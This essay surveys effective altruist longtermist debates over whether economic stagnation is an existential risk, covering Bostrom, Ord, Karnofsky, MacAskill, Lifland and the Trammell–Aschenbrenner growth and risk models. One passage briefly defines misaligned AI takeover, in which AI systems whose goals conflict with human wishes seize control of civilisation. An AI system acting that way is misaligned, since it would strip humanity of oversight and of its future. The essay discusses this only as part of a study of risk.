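# How effective altruist longtermists rank stagnation against AI as an existential risk

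## What longtermists mean by stagnation, collapse and existential catastrophe

Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where money and careers will do the most good. It developed around 2010, largely in Oxford, and at first focused mainly on global poverty. Many of its leading figures have since turned to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry most about events that could permanently ruin that future, and they disagree about which of these are likely. Most rank advanced AI first. Stagnation, a less familiar candidate, is a lasting slowdown of technological progress and economic growth towards zero that is not caused by a catastrophe.

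The best-known longtermist is the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded several of the movement's organisations and made the case for longtermism to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In an interview that August with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he had helped to found, he argued that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive now can make a difference to their lives. He presented the long-run future as one priority among several. He calls the stronger thesis that it is the most important of all "strong longtermism", and was less happy to defend it in public. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that he had moved his own research to preparing for human-level AI within a few years.

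Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to charity. They had pledged over 1.5 billion dollars by the time Andy Fitch interviewed Ord about the book. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and set out his view of the coming century on his blog, Cold Takes. Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the field's central term, "existential risk", in *Existential Risks* (2002).

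### Existential catastrophe in Ord and Bostrom

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes his remark that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds by the outcome they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves a world permanently without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in "a terrible form, with little or no value". Because the outcome must be permanent, a war that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt civilisation over a few centuries.

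Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, had classified existential risks differently, by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. Technological maturity means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity could go extinct before reaching it, or survive but never reach it, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. It could also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realisation), or reach it well but later ruin its prospects (subsequent ruination).

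Permanent stagnation has three types in this scheme. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present capability and never regains it. In a plateau, progress levels off somewhere above the present level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation collapses and recovers in an endless cycle. Bostrom thinks this would need an unusual cause that is strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and that can strike again each time regardless of what the survivors have learned.

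Ord's unrecoverable collapse is a kind of permanent stagnation in Bostrom's classification, but Bostrom's plateau has no obvious place among Ord's three forms of existential catastrophe. A comfortable civilisation that stayed near today's level for ever would hardly be a dystopia in the ordinary sense, but it would still fit Ord's general definition because most of its potential would be gone.

On Bostrom's figures, a civilisation that stays on Earth for good loses all but one part in 10^36 of the possible value, however pleasant it is. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. If our descendants settle other star systems and most minds run on computers, his lower estimate is 10^54 years of subjective life, or about 10^52 ordinary lives. Someone who doubts that software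 minds have lives worth counting will put the loss lower, but Bostrom's figure for biological humans alone, 10^34 life-years, is still far more than Earth could support.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys four broad approaches to defining the term and finds the extinction-only concept useful but too narrow for the cases of interest. Treating stagnation as an existential risk requires one of the wider concepts.

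The AI scenario that longtermists fear most is misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human wishes take control of civilisation. In Bostrom's scheme, it usually falls into a different category from stagnation. He counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", so a takeover that killed every human could still be a flawed realisation, in which the machines reach technological maturity but use it poorly. One of his examples is a wealthy future run by machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

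Estimates of these risks are credences, or subjective probabilities. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such figures depend heavily on judgment.

### Karnofsky's argument that growth must end

People alive today have only known a world economy that grows by a few per cent a year, and most expect that to continue. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) argues against that expectation, mostly by using compound interest.

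He assumes growth of 2 per cent a year after inflation. This is below the current world rate, but he chose it as a fair guess for economies that are already rich and can no longer grow by catching up. Since 1.02^35 is about 2, the economy would double about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would have doubled about 234 times and be about 3×10^70 times its present size.

Karnofsky next estimates how many atoms the galaxy contains. He divides the highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way by the mass of a hydrogen atom and gets 5.4×10^69, so the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10^70 atoms. Nobody could leave it within 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. If growth continued for that long, which is less time than people have been farming, every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He does not call this unimaginable,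 but he would not bet on it.

He also cites an energy calculation that reaches a limit sooner. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. For a civilisation confined to Earth, waste heat would become a problem much earlier. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that power use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would make the planet uninhabitable in roughly 300 years. Power use need not grow that fast, however. When they varied productivity and population across plausible ranges, the limit arrived in a few hundred years or never. They conclude that growth could continue for a thousand years or more and that the date of any limit is very uncertain. Physics therefore gives little reason to expect growth to stop in the next few centuries.

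Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pattern of growth to end. Growth can fade out, which he calls stagnation. A disaster can wipe out civilisation or damage it so badly that it never regains today's level of growth, which he calls collapse. Or growth can speed up, which he calls explosion, and reach its limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for about 250 years at most, and one that doubled every month for about 20 years. Growth also slows down at the end of an explosion, but by then the economy is far larger.

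Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely of the three. Growth has accelerated over the very long run, and a return to zero would break that pattern. His main evidence is David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman took estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted a model with random shocks, in which the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy. The idea is that a larger economy can innovate more, which makes it larger still. Starting from 2019, the fitted model projects infinite output, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Karnofsky treats "infinite" as shorthand for the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits.

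Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and got an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half. Roodman acknowledges that growth was faster than his own model implies in the nineteenth century, and has been slower and steadier than it implies since 1990. The recent pattern is what one would expect early in a stagnation. The long record shows that growth has broken out of slow periods before, but it is much weaker evidence that growth will do so again.

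Karnofsky thinks another acceleration could come from technology that multiplies the number of minds working on new ideas, such as digital copies of people or sufficiently advanced AI. Longtermists use "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Whether explosive growth is more likely than stagnation depends largely on whether such AI arrives.

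### The dispute over atoms

The argument's step from atoms to value drew the most criticism. An economy grows when people produce things they value more, and a better song or algorithm need not contain more matter than the old one. MacAskill relies on the same limit in his book, and Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, could not see why value added per atom should ever have to stop rising. An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made the point by dividing Jeff Bezos's fortune of 200 billion dollars by his 78 organs, which gives about 3 billion per organ but doesn't help predict how rich he could become.

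In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that an economy of this size is possible in theory and asks what it would take. Suppose someone discovers an experience that the market values at 10^85 dollars, about 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. The economy would reach that size if just one person had the experience. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that highly, and their own life at no more than a year of world output, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If one such person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, they would probably all die.

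He then assumes, more generously, that the best second of a human life is worth a year of world output, that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person living a perfect year. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach even this limit in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky puts 3×10^8 seconds in a year, which is ten times too many; the correct number makes the date a little over a century earlier.) After another 1,200 years of such growth, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better than a perfect year.

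The sums come out this way because an economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes only about 116 years to grow tenfold. If the ceiling were a trillion times higher than Karnofsky supposed, growth could continue for another 1,400 years. Another commenter proposed basing the limit on information instead of atoms. The information that any region of space can hold also has a physical maximum, and the calculation for the whole galaxy gave 12,395 years until growth reaches it.

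Value could escape such limits altogether only if it grew with the number of ways of arranging matter, which is astronomically larger than the amount of matter. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) consider this possibility in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* and argue that value in the broadest sense is also finite, though the bound is vastly higher. Their limit on economic output is tighter. Because nothing travels faster than light, the resources within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, which any steady exponential eventually overtakes. They calculate that even if humanity converted the galaxy's entire mass into people who each produced 10^100 dollars of value a year, the average return over 100,000 years would be only 0.3 per cent a year.

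Karnofsky describes his argument as an intuition pump and says it was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". He also argues, without assuming any ceiling, that a civilisation that understood how to arrange matter for such enormous value would probably do it in a burst rather than by growing at 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years. That seems right, and it means his conclusion holds even if the figure of 8,200 years is uncertain.

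### Three things called stagnation

Karnofsky introduces stagnation as the economy reaching its "maximum size". A reader objected that this could mean either the largest size physics allows or the largest size the economy happens to reach. The ambiguity matters because the argument about atoms shows only that growth must end at the physical limits, which would not be a disaster. A civilisation that stopped growing after reaching technological maturity would have done what Bostrom hopes for. He calls it an existential success if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies with the universe.

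MacAskill worries about a stall that begins much sooner, when people can already build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens but have no dependable protection against them. Many longtermists believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to make itself safe. If they are right, a stall would prolong that period. The key quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe in a given period, such as a century, if none has happened before it.

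Lost time matters very little to longtermists. Bostrom considers a delay of even several million years "brief" beside the billions that remain, so a thousand-year stall that ended in renewed progress would leave humanity's potential practically intact, however grim it was for the people who lived through it. Longtermists worry about the risks humanity would face during the stall. Even a long stall would be a minor matter if the hazard rate were negligible, but a few centuries at a high rate could be enough to cause human extinction.

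Only Bostrom's permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe by definition, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. A stall could become an existential catastrophe if civilisation collapsed during it and never recovered, or if something held technology back indefinitely, such as a stable global regime that blocks further change, which is Bostrom's example. He doubts that a plateau would last without such a cause, because over longer periods humanity becomes more likely either to reach maturity or to collapse and perhaps go extinct.

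## How likely stagnation is and how long it would last

MacAskill expects growth to stall long before it reaches any physical limit. New ideas are getting harder to find, so steady technological progress requires more and more researchers, but the world's population will probably peak and then fall this century. He makes this argument in chapter 7 of *What We Owe The Future* and gives most of the numbers behind it in the book's end notes.

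### Why growth needs more and more researchers

Past discoveries give researchers better tools, such as the internet, but also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. Albert Einstein revolutionised physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk. A century later, finding the Higgs boson took thousands of people and the Large Hadron Collider, which cost nearly $5 billion. MacAskill thinks this growing difficulty outweighs the benefit of better tools.

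Economists capture this in "semi-endogenous" growth models. In the long run, these models come down to a simple relation:

growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort ÷ β

Here β is the percentage by which research effort must grow to advance technology by 1 per cent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at about 3 for the US economy, measuring technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. MacAskill uses 2, which is more favourable to growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner calculated that figure for him from output per person, which grew 3.7-fold in the United States between 1950 and 2014, or about 2 per cent a year. Research effort grew about 12-fold over those years, or roughly 4 per cent a year, and 4 divided by 2 gives a β of 2. Each doubling of technology takes a fourfold increase in research effort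 if β is 2, and an eightfold increase if it is 3.

With β at 2, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year produces 2 per cent annual growth in technology. If effort then stops growing, technological growth in the model falls to 1 per cent after 25 years and 0.4 per cent after a century, and approaches zero in the long run. Technology takes 75 years to double, another 300 to double again, and another 1,200 to double a third time. If effort instead shrinks by 1 per cent a year, technology never exceeds about 2.2 times its starting level.

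MacAskill's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find also comes partly from Bloom and colleagues. They define research productivity as the growth a given amount of research produces, and find that it has fallen 41-fold in the United States since the 1930s. MacAskill extends the comparison back to 1800 with a rough calculation. Productivity in England, then the technological leader, grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1810 and 1870, which is close to modern rates. Meanwhile, the population that could contribute to research at the frontier has grown at least 15-fold, and the share of it doing research has grown about 30-fold. Research effort has therefore risen roughly 500-fold while the growth rate has stayed about the same, so research productivity has fallen roughly 500-fold.

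Neither of those increases can go on indefinitely. The share of people doing research rose about ninefold between 1930 and 2020, and the United States spent 3.1 per cent of its output on research and development in 2019. Another ninefold rise would take that spending to more than a quarter of output, and a further ninefold rise would take it above 100 per cent.

MacAskill relies on a 2020 population forecast by Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues. They expect the world's population to peak shortly after the middle of the century and to be well below the peak by 2100 if women's education and access to contraceptives keep improving. In 2019, the United Nations forecast that population growth would slow but continue until 2100. MacAskill sides with Vollset and colleagues, who argue that the United Nations underestimates how far birth rates will fall. If they are right, research effort will eventually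 shrink unless something other than people can supply it.

### Four paths for the century

MacAskill divides the possible futures up to 2100 into four and estimates the probability of each. He thinks the most likely, at 35 per cent, is that growth slows and tends towards stagnation. He gives 30 per cent to faster growth, perhaps driven by AI, 25 per cent to growth continuing at 2 to 4 per cent a year, and 10 per cent to a global catastrophe that kills billions of people. He warns that someone could very reasonably hold very different views, and that he would probably disagree with several of his own numbers by the time the book came out. The stagnation category is broad, and would presumably include a world economy that was growing by half a per cent a year in 2100 and still slowing.

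MacAskill ranks steady growth only third. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives a theoretical reason to doubt that it will last. In most models meant to explain growth, a constant rate requires some parameter to have exactly the right value. With a slightly different value, growth either accelerates without limit or fades to nothing. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 per cent chance that semi-endogenous models are the right explanation of recent steady growth. In those models, growth has been steady because the number of researchers has kept rising, and it slows when population growth does.

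The same theory allows for explosive growth, which Davidson defines as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could replace human researchers would restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible this century.

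Economists who forecast growth mostly expect neither stagnation nor much faster growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, their average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. He found that a normal curve fitted their answers well, which implies about a 16 per cent chance that growth averages below 1 per cent. That is less than half the probability MacAskill gives to stagnation, although growth below 1 per cent doesn't exactly match what he means by stagnation. The economists rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI.

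The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks a growth explosion is unlikely. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he points out that scientific progress has slowed, the steady shrinking of computer chips is nearing its end, and many machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90 per cent of their energy into motion. He also doubts that AI systems designing better AI would change much. People already use their best computers to design the next generation, and even if a million times as many agents were working on better software, limits on hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

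Vinding thought the rapid growth in computing power used to train the largest AI systems had ended in 2018, but it continued for years afterwards. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because it applies however capable the software becomes. But it is much better evidence against growth of 30 per cent a year than against growth of 2 or 3 per cent, so it does little to show that stagnation is likely.

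### Why Lifland puts the chance at 5 per cent

Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, published the most detailed challenge to MacAskill's numbers soon after the book appeared in 2022. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 5 per cent. Five Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, gave estimates from 1 to 10 per cent, and their combined forecast was also 5 per cent.

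Most of the disagreement is about AI. Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 80 per cent if no catastrophe comes first, which leaves at most 20 per cent for stagnation. One of his reasons was a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She estimated about a 50 per cent chance by 2100 even if developing such AI took as much computation as all of animal evolution. Lifland treated her estimate as a rough lower bound.

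MacAskill did not state a credence for transformative AI, so Lifland inferred one of about 33 per cent by adding the 30 per cent for faster growth to MacAskill's figure for AI takeover. In the endnotes, MacAskill calls a higher figure plausible, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. But he also cites evidence for a much lower chance, including Davidson's estimate of about 20 per cent by 2100, and says the evidence falls far short of making such AI nearly certain this century.

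If transformative AI has a 33 per cent chance, MacAskill's 35 per cent for stagnation implies about a 52 per cent chance of stagnation in a world without transformative AI (35 out of 67). Lifland's equivalent figure is 25 per cent, from a 5 per cent chance of stagnation and a 20 per cent chance of no transformative AI. Combining Lifland's AI forecast with MacAskill's 52 per cent would put stagnation at about 10 per cent. The difference in their AI forecasts therefore accounts for about 25 of the 30 percentage points between their stagnation estimates.

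One of Lifland's two main reasons for going below 52 per cent was that official statistics may miss much of the progress of recent decades. People would give up a lot of income to keep their search engines, but free services add little to measured output, and research may take many years to affect output. He thought it plausible that the true rate of productivity growth had risen 5- to 50-fold since 1800, in which case research productivity would have fallen only 10- to 100-fold.

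MacAskill had anticipated the point about free services, noting that economists who tried to correct for them found that they explain only a small part of the recent slowdown. Statistics also missed a great deal in the past, such as the value of running water, electric light and the telephone, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has got worse. Lifland was not persuaded, because he thinks the internet has helped researchers far more than the telephone did. But even a fivefold rise would put true growth at 8 to 10 per cent a year, enough to double living standards in less than a decade, and it is hard to believe that statistics have missed so much growth from free online services. A smaller error is more plausible, but it would only lower β and make growth fade more slowly.

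His second reason is that countries could turn to technologies they now avoid. Human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or close to it, and Lifland thinks taboos are the main obstacle. A country facing stagnation could use cloning or enhancement to raise more talented researchers, and might become a world power as a result. MacAskill discusses cloning too, and quotes a scientist who helped clone monkeys as saying that "technically, there is no barrier to human cloning". They disagree about whether governments would break the taboo, and there is little evidence either way. Any benefit would also take a couple of decades, since the children would have to grow up first.

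### How long a stall would last

Earlier slowdowns were regional. Science in the Islamic world slowed markedly sometime between 1200 and 1400 but continued in other societies. A worldwide stall could end if just one country restarted sustained progress. There are many cultures, and each changes over the centuries, so it seems likely that one would eventually succeed.

MacAskill gives two reasons why restarting growth could take a very long time. One is that the world may be turning into a single culture. If that culture became hostile to science or uninterested in it, there might be no other culture left to pursue it, especially under a world government. The other is the falling population. A small country that valued science would have too few researchers to restart growth on its own, and would first have to grow its population for centuries. Its people would see no economic benefit in their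 lifetimes, so they would need some other motive for having large families.

MacAskill notes that modern secular culture has already drawn some religious groups with high birth rates towards smaller families, so such groups may not restart growth. He still does not expect stagnation to last for ever. He thinks a culture could make itself permanent with human-level AI, but a stagnant world would by definition lack it. Over many thousands of years, he expects cultures to change and one of them eventually to restart growth.

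He uses simple numbers to show how much a small chance of a very long stall raises the average length. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that stagnation lasts 200 years and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts 10,000. The average is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years, and the unlikely long stall contributes 1,000 of them.

Lifland put the chance of a stall lasting 10,000 years or more at less than 2 per cent, and the expected length of a stall at about 600 years. He thought the world was still fairly varied, and gave less than a 5 per cent chance that it would become uniform and stay that way for millennia. Stagnation would also make uniformity harder to enforce, because a would-be world government would lack the technology. He took falling population more seriously, but thought this risk also depended on the world becoming uniform. In a varied world, a few groups with high birth rates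 would end the decline, because their descendants would eventually make up most of the population. He found a long stall most plausible if repeated catastrophes kept prolonging it, but the way to address that is to prevent the catastrophes or prepare for recovery.

Lifland's argument about birth rates seems the better one over thousands of years, since a group that keeps having large families for even a few centuries can grow enormously. The argument is much weaker over two or three centuries. Even if the chance of a 10,000-year stall were only 2 per cent, MacAskill's average stall would still last 396 years.

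Longer stagnation leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen. If both views assume the same fairly small risk per century, the total risk from stagnation is roughly proportional to its probability multiplied by its expected length.

| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33% (Lifland's inference) | 80% |
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |
| Stagnation if transformative AI does not arrive | 52% | 25% |
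| Expected length of a stall | 1,180 years (illustration) | 600 years |
| Probability × length | 413 years | 30 years |

Lifland concluded that MacAskill overrated this risk by a factor of about ten, multiplying a sevenfold difference in probability by a 1.5-fold difference in length. The factor would be nearly 14 with the 1,180-year length from MacAskill's illustration. In earlier drafts, Lifland estimated a factor of 25, from a tenfold difference in probability and a 2.5-fold difference in length. After discussing the drafts with others, he decided he had understated the evidence for falling research productivity and the arguments for a long period of stagnation.

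### AI research and growth in 2026

The researchers in the growth relation need not be human. MacAskill himself made this point in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, suggesting that automated research might bring thousands of years' worth of technological progress within a lifetime. If AI made research effort grow by 20 per cent a year, then with a β of 2 technology would grow by 10 per cent a year, even if the population were falling.

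AI systems have since begun to produce research results, most visibly in mathematics. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel referred to "the current explosion of maths progress" when introducing an interview with an AI researcher (Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*). Measured productivity has not jumped in the same way. US productivity rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the long-run trend (Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth within the third quarter was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent (Newsroom America (2026), *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*), but the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 per cent, and single quarters vary a lot.

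These figures do little to show whether MacAskill or Lifland is right. A new theorem adds almost nothing to output in the year someone proves it, and Lifland had expected a delay between research and growth. MacAskill's forecast does not require a slowdown yet either, because it depends on a population decline that begins after the middle of the century. Productivity growth near 2 per cent would be stronger evidence against Lifland if it lasted for many years after AI had taken over most research.

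Forecasts of when that will happen have become much earlier. Until mid-2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues AI is already speeding up AI research, and cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic.

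Others expect advanced AI to take longer. Later that November, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

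Even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, thinks full automation is as likely as not within 14 years. Lifland inferred that MacAskill's credence was only one in three for the whole century. People who debate AI timelines in public may be unusually confident that such AI is coming, and the bottlenecks Vinding describes could still limit its effect on growth. But someone who shared Erdil's median and assigned another 30 per cent to the six decades after 2040 would reach Lifland's 80 per cent. The chance of stagnation would then be about 10 per cent, even if MacAskill is right about what happens without transformative AI.

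## How stagnation could lead to existential catastrophe

A civilisation that stalled near today's level of technology would keep its weapons without developing the vaccines, detection systems and other defences that might make them much less dangerous. Even a small risk of existential catastrophe in each century would add up over a long stall.

Humanity has been through much longer periods of almost no growth, but it faced mainly natural risks then. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. That comes to little more than 1 per cent over 10,000 years.

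Human-made risks are harder to estimate, and even defensive research can go wrong. Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease probably began with a leak from a company that made vaccines against it, according to government reports MacAskill cites in What We Owe The Future. He also cites forecasts from the website Metaculus, which in November 2021 implied a 0.6 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 95 per cent of people by 2100.

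MacAskill describes the risk from a stall as "purely additive" because, once growth resumed, humanity would still face the same dangers from technologies not yet invented as it would have without the stall. This assumes that people would learn nothing during the stall that helped them handle those dangers.

### Adding up the risk

If the hazard rate is h per century and never changes, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − h)^n. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^n.

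MacAskill puts the chance of civilisation ending this century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a higher hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent a century, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The table applies all three rates to MacAskill's example of a 90 per cent chance that a stall lasts 200 years and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts 10,000.

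| Risk per century | Risk over 200 years | Risk over 10,000 years | Average risk from a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 63.4% | 8.1% |
| 9.5% | 18.1% | over 99.9% | 26.3% |

With MacAskill's range for h, a stall would carry a 1.1 to 8.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. About four-fifths of that risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that the stall lasts 10,000 years. If that chance were 2 per cent, the range would fall to between 0.4 and 3.2 per cent. These numbers assume that a stall happens, and they illustrate the mechanism and are not MacAskill's own forecast.

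The hazard rate would probably not stay constant. It could rise if dangerous knowledge spread to more people, or fall if governments agreed on better controls, even without new technology. Using an average rate in the formula also overstates the risk of a long stall when the true rate is uncertain. In a note on collapse, MacAskill imagines someone who is 90 per cent confident that the chance of civilisation collapsing is 1 per cent a century, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 40 per cent. The average is 4.9 per cent. If the rist were 4.9 per cent in every century, the chance of at least one collapse in 10,000 years would be over 99 per cent. But if the true rate is either 1 or 40 per cent throughout, the chance is only 67 per cent, because the rate is probably the lower one.

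### Why faster growth might be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner first developed an economic model of this problem alone, and the economist Philip Trammell joined him for the 2024 version. They begin with a simple case in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level can bring dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as fast vaccine development.

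Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^−X. One can also calculate X by multiplying the hazard rate at each level of technology by the time humanity is at that level, then adding the results. If humanity takes 50 years to pass through levels with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, those years add 0.05 to X. If technology advances twice as fast, the same levels take 25 years and add 0.025.

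This argument holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, because humanity would have reached them anyway and faster progress means it spends less time at them. People at the time may still think faster progress is reducing humanity's chances of survival, because it raises the hazard rate sooner.

If X is infinite on the present path, catastrophe is certain unless the path changes, so faster growth cannot make it more likely. A temporary acceleration would not prevent the catastrophe, but a permanent one could make X finite and survival possible. If X is already finite, faster growth reduces it. A permanent stall always makes X infinite, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Going back to a safer time would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first,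 but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

None of this gives any reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. The hazard rate becomes

hazard rate = constant × A^a × x^b, with b > a > 0 and b > 1

Here A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. If x stays the same, better technology raises the hazard rate. But because b is larger than a, a society that kept its consumption fixed and used all the gains from growth for safety would become steadily safer.

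A poor society benefits greatly from extra consumption, so at first the planner sets x at 1 and risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually the planner gives up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Risk therefore follows an inverted U, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve for pollution. This happens at any discount rate, so the planner need not care much about distant generations. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a better future also gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety now.

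In their simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, so even a large acceleration has a modest effect.

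In this model, catastrophe is certain in the long run unless each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the doubling before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does.

Growth must also stay fast enough. With the simulation's parameters, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time. They chose some of those parameters to make the illustration clear, so the fifth power is not a reliable estimate. If research effort stopped growing and each doubling of technology took four times as much research, technology would grow only with the square root of time. Risk would eventually decline, but too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. Slow growth could therefore be fatal in this model even if growth never stopped completely.

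### How the model changed

The first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) divided the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector, each with its own workers and scientists. In its model, risk rose with total consumption and fell with total spending on safety. Humanity's survival depended on which effect was stronger as the economy grew. If consumption raised risk much more strongly than safety spending lowered it, and research became harder quickly enough, no policy could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

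Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, kept this approach and the inverted U. The 2024 version instead takes the growth of technology as given and ties the hazard rate directly to technology. It also shows that faster growth can help even if rising wealth has no effect on safety, and considers risks from the act of developing a technology. The 2019 draft warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. The 2024 version's strongest claim about stagnation is that a permanent stall can make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe inevitable.

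### When faster growth is more dangerous

The argument for speed assumes that dangerous and protective technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of how fast dangerous technology advances. The hazard rate is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology and t is time. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. Accelerating only the dangerous technology, so that A grows faster than 1 + t, makes cumulative risk infinite and catastrophe certain.

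Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates "state hazard", which builds up over time at a given level of technology, from "step hazard", which comes from making each advance. Slower progress adds state hazard but does not change the total step hazard if humanity eventually makes the same advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow step hazard to depend on how many experiments happen at once. If each experiment carries the same risk regardless of the others, the speed of progress doesn't affect total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, faster progress raises total risk unless people respond with enough extra safety measures. In their model, those measures require unusually little sacrifice because each one can protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases works like this, but safety equipment that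 every laboratory needs does not.

If all the risk came from technological advances, a permanent stall would be safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only extinction and similarly complete losses of welfare as existential catastrophes, so a stall that Bostrom would call one can count as survival in their model.

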